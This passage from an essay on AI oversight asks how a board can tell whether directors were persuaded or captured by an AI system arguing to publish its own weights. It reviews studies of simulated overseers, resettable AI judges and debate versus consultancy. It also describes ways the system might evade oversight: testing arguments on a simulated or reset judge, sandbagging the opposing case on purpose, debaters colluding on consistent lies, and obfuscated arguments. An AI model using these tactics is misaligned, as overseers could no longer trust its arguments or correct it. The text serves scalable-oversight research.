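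Suppose the second case works, and a director who was 95 per cent sure that publishing was right is now 95 per cent sure that it is wrong. If her confidence were well calibrated, so that she was right about 95 per cent of the things she was 95 per cent sure of, a reversal that large should happen at most one time in 19. If it happened more often, her later confidence that publishing was right would average less than 95 per cent, and a rational listener's later confidence must average out to her current confidence. The chance of that reversal followed by a full return in a third fortnight would be at most 1 in 361. A director who goes back and forth like this, as Alexander did with Velikovsky, is almost certainly following whoever spoke last.

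A single reversal is harder to interpret, because the second case may have exposed a real mistake in the first. If so, she was too sure after the first fortnight, and the second corrected her. Further rounds should help distinguish this from capture. If she is following the evidence, her opinion should swing less each time as both sides run out of new points, whereas if she is captured, the swings may stay just as large.

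She learns much less if she holds firm. Suppose the case for publishing would convince 80 of 100 people like her, and 60 of those 80 would have been convinced of the opposite if they had heard that case first. Suppose also that half of the 60 stick with whichever case they hear first. When all 80 hear the second case, 30 change their minds and 50 hold firm, but 30 of those 50 could have been convinced of either side. Holding firm therefore lowers the chance that she could have been convinced of either side only from 75 per cent to 60.

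In this example, everyone who changes her mind was open to either side. In reality, a few people would probably change their minds only because they heard the second case last. The participants in the conspiracy-theory experiments who gave up their new beliefs had also just heard that the first AI might have misled them. A second fortnight of argument wouldn't include that warning.

### A simulated director

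A simulated overseer avoids order effects because it can be given the opposite case without having been given the first. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. Each person answered surveys and talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life story and opinions. To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to imitate the person. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

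The researchers then compared the simulations' answers with people's real answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They left those questions out of the information they gave the model. Simulations that knew only facts such as a person's age, sex and race matched the person's answer 60.4 per cent of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common answer. Simulations based on the interview matched 69.4 per cent of the time, and adding the surveys raised this to 72.8 per cent. When people answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 79.5 per cent of the time. The original version of the study is well known for a figure of 85 per cent, which is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency, not the share of answers that were right.

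These results are impressive, but the questions were similar to what the model had already read. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring it on about four in ten. In games played for real money, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. They also exaggerated people's reactions. In five published experiments, the effects were typically about five times as large on the simulated people as on the real ones.

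Simulations of a person are less accurate on new questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, simulated people using their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulations with the same people's real answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article, the correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, the simulated answers were also no closer to the person's than answers simulated from 14 demographic facts alone.

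### Would the simulation give in to the same arguments?

To answer the director's question, a simulation has to predict how she would respond to a strong argument, which is a different skill from predicting her opinions. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three subjects, including universal basic income, then had them read three online comments on each subject and answer again. Six language models each simulated every participant.

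When the models knew a person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no consistent bias for or against the statements when they predicted the final one. But they were still wrong about individuals by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting opinion from the person's demographics and personality, all six failed. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and they held too few extreme opinions. The models also couldn't tell which of the three comments a person had found most convincing, and their rankings had almost no correlation with the person's. The system might convince a simulated director with that defect for reasons that would never have moved the real one.

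Other experiments have had similar results. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, simulated 341 people who had seen other participants' opinions on political statements and could then revise their own. With 11 of the 12 models, the simulated people moved towards those opinions more than the real people had. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with users of an online forum who say whether a reply changed their minds. New content and assertive language swayed the people more, while the models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to formatting. All the models were also harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as observers instead of playing the person.

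Moore and colleagues studied conversations rather than single messages. GPT-5 argued against whichever side a person leaned towards, and the person reported their belief after each of its messages. About half of the people hardly changed their belief. The others moved by an average of about 44 points out of 100, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back. A simulated director should reproduce this difference between people, not move everyone by a moderate amount.

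To do this, the researchers gave their simulation an explicit set of linked beliefs. For example, believing that short videos damage attention makes someone more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. The program splits each of the persuader's messages into separate claims, adjusts the beliefs each claim affects, and then writes a reply. A language model rated how human the conversations seemed, giving this simulation 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary language model playing a person 65.

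A simulation can seem human without matching a particular person, though. In a small test with 76 people on one topic, the new simulation predicted what specific individuals came to believe with an average error of 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary model. Using a different real person who had started with similar beliefs gave an error of 0.151. So the simulation was about as good a guide to someone as a stranger with similar opinions, and a board can already learn from strangers with a split panel.

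Anyone who builds a simulated director could start by having the system make its original case to the simulation. If the simulation isn't convinced, it is a bad copy, because the real director was. But a simulation that agrees with everybody would also pass, so it also needs to hear arguments the director is known to have rejected. It must start from the opinion she wrote down before the fortnight.

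An accurate simulation of the director would also help the persuader, which could test a thousand versions of its case on the simulation and show her only the one that worked best. Moore and colleagues warn that better simulations could help people manipulate others as well as study manipulation. A board that has a simulation made should therefore keep it, and the interviews used to build it, away from the system the board oversees. Even that may not be enough, because the system could build its own simulation from its two weeks of conversation with her.

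### An overseer that can start again

Suppose the board gives the first review of the system's proposals to another AI model. The model's operators can save its exact state, have the system argue for publishing, then restore the saved state and have the system argue against publishing. They also have to delete any notes the model kept from the first conversation, so that it has no memory of that conversation and no bias toward the side it heard first.

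A model's responses vary a little from run to run, so the operators should repeat the test many times. Suppose the model accepts the case for publishing in 80 of 100 runs and the case against in 70 of 100. Since every run starts from the same state, the chance that the model would have accepted the opposite case is 70 per cent, give or take about nine points. The same results from a split panel of people could give only a range for that chance.

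Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had models try to persuade one another. They fixed the listener's opening message and opinion on each claim, so that every persuader faced the same listener. GPT-4o was over 50 per cent more resistant to misinformation than Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, but more flexible about subjective claims, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell laboratory-grown meat. This suggests that a model's resistance depends partly on already knowing the answer. An AI overseer that can't be talked out of textbook facts might therefore still give in on whether to publish the weights, a question with no textbook answer. The persuaders argued only for each claim, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would have accepted either side.

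Those models date from 2024. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on models that help with legal decisions, cites earlier work in which larger models and models that reason at length before answering were harder to persuade.

More recent models can still be persuaded in strange ways. Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true, or that it was false. On average, this moved the ordinary language models playing people further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition moved the simulated person by 89 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by less than one. Compared with five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the repeating persuader ranked second against the ordinary simulated listener. The listeners could also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. One went from 1 per cent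 to 93 per cent belief that felons should regain the right to vote, but when it started at 99 per cent, the case against didn't move it.

These listeners were models playing people, without extended reasoning, so a model told to judge carefully as itself would probably do better. Still, we can't assume that an AI judge responds to the quality of an argument. A board can easily check by having the system argue both for and against hundreds of claims whose answers are known, restoring the judge's state each time. The judge has to accept the true claims as well as resist the false ones.

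Resetting the judge also helps anyone who wants to fool it. A persuader with a copy of the model could keep resetting it and trying new messages until one worked. The judge's success rate on ordinary cases would then be little guide to how it would handle that message.

The four methods make different mistakes, so a board that can afford several shouldn't simply average their results.

| Method | What it estimates | Main error | Direction of the error |
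|---|---|---|---|
| Asking herself | What she believes the opposite case would have done to her | She mistakes the view she was persuaded of for her own | Makes her look harder to persuade than she was |
| Hearing the opposite case afterwards | Whether it can convince her now that she has heard the first case | The first case changes how she hears the second | If she holds firm, she may look harder to persuade than she was; if she turns, the last word may make her look easier |
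| Simulated overseer | What a model imitating her would come to believe | It responds to arguments as a language model does | Usually makes her look too quick to change her mind, but may miss a sudden, complete conversion |
| Resetting an AI overseer | How often that model accepts each side from the same state | The result holds only for that model, its instructions and the cases it heard | Makes the model look harder to fool than it would be if a persuader had practised on a copy |

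## Does hearing an equally skilled opponent answer the question?

The board could bring in a second persuader, as skilled as the system, to argue against publishing, let the two answer each other in front of the directors, and see which side wins. It may then not need to estimate how persuasive the opposite case would have been. Researchers call this method debate and usually compare it with consultancy, in which a judge hears only one adviser, whom the researchers have assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

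A debate doesn't show whether the system alone could have convinced the directors that publishing was wrong. It gives them a conviction that they reached in a different way, with its own likelihood ratio. With one persuader, the ratio depended partly on how that persuader came to take its side. In a debate somebody argues each side whatever the truth is, so only the contest counts. Suppose the debater with the true side wins with probability *w*, whichever side that is. Publishing then wins with probability *w* if it is right and 1 − *w* if it is wrong, so:

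likelihood ratio = *w* / (1 − *w*)

If the true side wins 84 per cent of debates, the ratio is 5.25, and a director who began at even odds should end up 84 per cent sure that the winning side is right. If the true side wins only half, the ratio is 1, and she learns nothing from the result.

### Lying and refuting

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than their human judges. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, *w* is above a half, and a debater who plays well enough will do best by being honest. The claim is a hypothesis about how much of an advantage truth keeps when an opponent can answer back, and the three authors wrote that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter.

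One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows why they expected it to hold. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a debater called Alice claims there are 78,500. She has to say how many are in the lower and upper halves of the range. Her two answers must add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, points out a false one. She then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob can win by refuting any one part of Alice's claim, and the judge only has to do some additions and one check instead of testing a million numbers.

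Irving and colleagues also listed ways that debate might fail with human judges, who may believe whatever fits their existing opinions or lose track of a long exchange. They wrote that debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge at the end. In their design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Most later experiments have told one debater to defend a wrong answer.

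### Consultancy is the director's question

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited people at New York University, most of them from its debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued over a hard question about it with two possible answers. The judge couldn't read the story, and saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In the debates, one person defended each answer, while in the consultancies a single expert defended an answer assigned at random.

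Consultancy is therefore an assigned-side trial with known answers. It measures what the director was worried about, because the same expert would have argued for the other answer if assigned to it. Human experts who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. Judges were right in 74 per cent of consultancies, so they must have believed truthful experts nearly 90 per cent of the time, if experts were assigned the right and wrong answers about equally often. That gives a ratio of about 2.2 between how often judges believed truthful experts and how often they believed deceptive ones.

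Two later experiments come even closer to her question. They are reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Both ran the consultant twice on each question, once for each answer. The language model acting as judge had no memory of the other run, so a completely captured judge, one that believed whatever the consultant argued, would be right in exactly half the runs. The language models that judged Khan and colleagues' consultancies were right 54 per cent of the time, close to that score.

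Kenton and colleagues point out, however, that beating a consultant who is wrong half the time doesn't prove much, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar criticism. Real AI systems usually choose which answer to argue for, so Kenton and colleagues looked separately at the consultancies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answer it would have picked itself. It picked correctly on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task. The judges, all language models, believed it about as readily when its choice was wrong as when it was right. This put its truth advantage close to 1, so nearly all the evidence came from its choice of side. When a second copy of the model argued for the other answer, judges followed the wrong choices much less often, but they also rejected a few more of the right ones.

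### Do more persuasive debaters help?

Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges made more mistakes when consultants were more persuasive, but fewer when debaters were, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. The study used the same kind of story questions, and made models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing.

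Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters. Accuracy rose from 78 to 84 per cent in debates and fell from 80 to 74 per cent in consultancies, though each change was small enough to be due to chance.

Kenton and colleagues' results were less encouraging. They tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when consultants were assigned a side. It clearly beat having the judge answer unaided only when the debaters had read an article that the judge hadn't. Stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly. Judges who read the article themselves did best, so a board that can check an analysis directly should do that before staging a debate about it.

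In the story experiments, a program also checked the debaters' quotations, but the directors' advisers would have no such check. Khan and colleagues think that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story. Many of the remaining mistakes came from poor debating or judging. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after one round. A board could avoid stopping too early by requiring another round whenever a director changes her mind.

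### Disputed facts and stronger models

More recent experiments have used questions judges already have opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge Covid-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played either both debaters or the single consultant.

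The consultant persuaded 75 per cent of the judges who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer and 51 per cent when it argued for a false one, a ratio of about 1.5. It did the most harm to judges with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of consultancies but only 9 per cent of debates. Sceptical judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

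Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much more capable debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The human judges were non-experts, and the debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers chose the judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic.

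| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden stories | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Covid-19 claims | People | 61% (consultancy group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
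| Carro and colleagues, little-known science | People | 51% (consultancy group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

Debate helped people in every row, but in the last it brought them only to 58 per cent, a ratio of about 1.4. This may be because these judges began with wrong beliefs or had no verified quotations to rely on. Their confidence was also less informative. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94 per cent of the time when they were at least 75 per cent sure, while Carro and colleagues' judges were right 74 per cent of the time at a similar level of confidence. Even a confident verdict from a debate of this kind would fall short of the 90 per cent certainty a careful board might require.

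Carro and colleagues also compared ways for a group to reach a verdict after the debate. Discussion hardly changed people's accuracy, which went from 63 to 62 per cent. When the researchers instead combined judges' separate verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65 per cent of the time. This is another reason for the nine directors to record their verdicts before they talk.

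AI judges benefited less reliably than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be chance. An AI overseer is useful for measuring persuasion because its operators can reset it, but it may not judge a debate well.

Style can also affect the result. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective mysteries with known culprits. Changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side on average, whether it was right or wrong.

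### Flaws that nobody can point to

Bob could refute Alice's count of the primes because he knew which half of the range she had lied about. Now suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob knows from a standard test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and the judge can't follow the test. Alice divides all the numbers that could be the smaller factor into a thousand ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of her thousand statements is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. If Bob must challenge one of them, he will probably choose a true one and lose.

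*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which the opponent can only guess at random where the error in an argument is, and so can't show it to the judge. If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent can't find the error, liars will win, but if she rejects every argument too long to check, honest debaters with long arguments will lose. The system's case for publishing could easily depend on hundreds of plausible estimates, one of which is badly wrong, and an opponent might be sure that the conclusion is false without being able to say which estimate is wrong.

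*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the problem. Bob gives a probability that each step is true, instead of having to name the false one. In the example, he would give each of the thousand statements a 99.9 per cent chance, and the small doubts would add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. Roughly, Alice can win only by finding a step where Bob's probability is clearly wrong, and she can't do that if she doesn't know which step is false either.

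This is a theoretical result about idealised debaters, and a board would still have to find out whether it works with real debaters and judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that earlier formal guarantees for debate treated the human's occasional judgements as correct by definition, although people may make mistakes when checking. For example, a director might confirm a false step because she misread a table.

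### Equal skill or different mistakes

A debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues addressed this by using two copies of the same model, which are equally skilled. But copies also share their mistakes. If the system has never learned of some way that criminals could misuse a published model, its copy won't warn the directors about it either.

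This problem doesn't show up in the experiments because Rahman, Kenton and Carro and their colleagues, who used the same model on both sides, knew the right answer and told one copy to defend it. Outside an experiment, both copies may believe the wrong answer. If they can choose their sides, they will agree and there will be no debate. If somebody assigns them opposite sides, the copy defending the right answer won't believe it. That is probably a handicap, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue better for what they believe. On the questions that the model gets wrong, *w* could therefore fall below a half, and winning the debate would be evidence against the winner's answer.

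A different company's model would probably make some different mistakes, but it may not be as skilled. The Elo scale, which chess players use and which Khan and colleagues used for debaters, can show how a skill gap affects the evidence. A 100-point lead on this scale means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Suppose arguing the true side adds 100 points. Between equals, a side then wins 64 per cent of debates if it is right and 36 per cent if it is wrong, so a win is 1.8 times as likely if it is right. Now suppose the directors' system is 200 points stronger than its opponent and argues for publishing. It wins 85 per cent of the time if publishing is right and 64 per cent if it is wrong, so its win is only 1.3 times as likely if publishing is right. A win by the weaker opponent is stronger evidence, because it is 2.4 times as likely if publishing is wrong.

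The gap is likely to matter more as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared methods of overseeing a stronger system in four games. Debate did best for a given difference in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

A board can look for unequal skill by running the debate twice before different panels, with the debaters swapping sides the second time. If the same debater wins both times, skill probably decided the results. If the same side wins both times, the results are better evidence about whether to publish, unless both debaters share a mistake.

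There is some evidence that variety helps among judges, but not yet that it helps among debaters. Carro and colleagues put seven AI judges on a panel, gave some a correct starting belief and others a false one, and had them discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 17 per cent of the time and a wrong one 9 per cent of the time. When the panel mixed different models playing different people, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11 per cent of the time and a wrong one 28 per cent of the time.

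### When there is no right answer to check

All of these experiments measured accuracy on questions with known answers. Nobody can measure *w* directly for the question of how much risk the company may take. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing the better of two immigration policies, where a compelling lie might beat the correct answer.

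Debate may still help with the facts that such a choice depends on. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters advising someone on a holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither holiday can be checked as the correct choice, but the traveller has learned something useful about passports. Similarly, an opponent might tell the directors that safeguards on a published model are easy to remove, which they need to know whatever they think about acceptable risk. They would still have no way to tell whether the winning side had a better view of that risk or was just more persuasive.

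### When the system argues against itself

The easiest way to hear the other side is to ask the system for it, but the result depends on how hard the system tries. The Romans who heard Carneades had to assume he tried as hard on the second day as on the first.

As in a split panel, the system could argue one side poorly on purpose. If its goal is to get the weights published, a weak case against publishing would make the directors more confident in its earlier case for it.

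Suppose an honest effort to argue against publishing would fail to convince a director 60 per cent of the time if publishing is right and 20 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Failure is then three times as likely if publishing is right (a likelihood ratio of 3), which would take her from even odds to 75 per cent sure that it is. If the system always argues badly on purpose when arguing against publishing, it will fail either way, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at even odds. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it is doing this, the probability of failure is 80 per cent if publishing is right and 60 per cent if it is wrong. The ratio is then 1.33, and she should be only 57 per cent sure.

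A system may argue the contrary case badly without meaning to. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly in Michael and colleagues' consultancies that judges were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when it defended the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be partly because developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. If such a system failed to make a good case against publishing, that would be some evidence that it believes publishing is right, but it could be mistaken. The directors can't tell from a weak speech whether the system lacked good arguments, lacked skill or held back.

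A contrary case that convinces the directors anyway is more informative than one that fails. It is therefore worth spending an afternoon asking the system to argue against its own position, as long as the directors don't take a failure to convince them as reassurance.

An independent opponent that gains when the directors reject publishing has a reason to try hard. Michael and colleagues gave their debaters this incentive by scoring each on the probability the judge finally gave its answer. The scoring was zero-sum, so neither debater had a reason to help the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but objected that the two could then collude by telling consistent lies. Two copies of one system might cooperate despite opposing rewards if both had the goal of getting the weights published, so the opponent should come from a different developer if possible.

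The reward can't make the opponent as skilled as the system, remove mistakes that both learned from the same data, or help a director follow an argument too long for her. It also gives the opponent a reason to win even if publishing is right, so the board should be as wary of the opponent's speeches as of the system's. Like the two sides of a split panel, the opponent needs the same information and preparation time as the system had.
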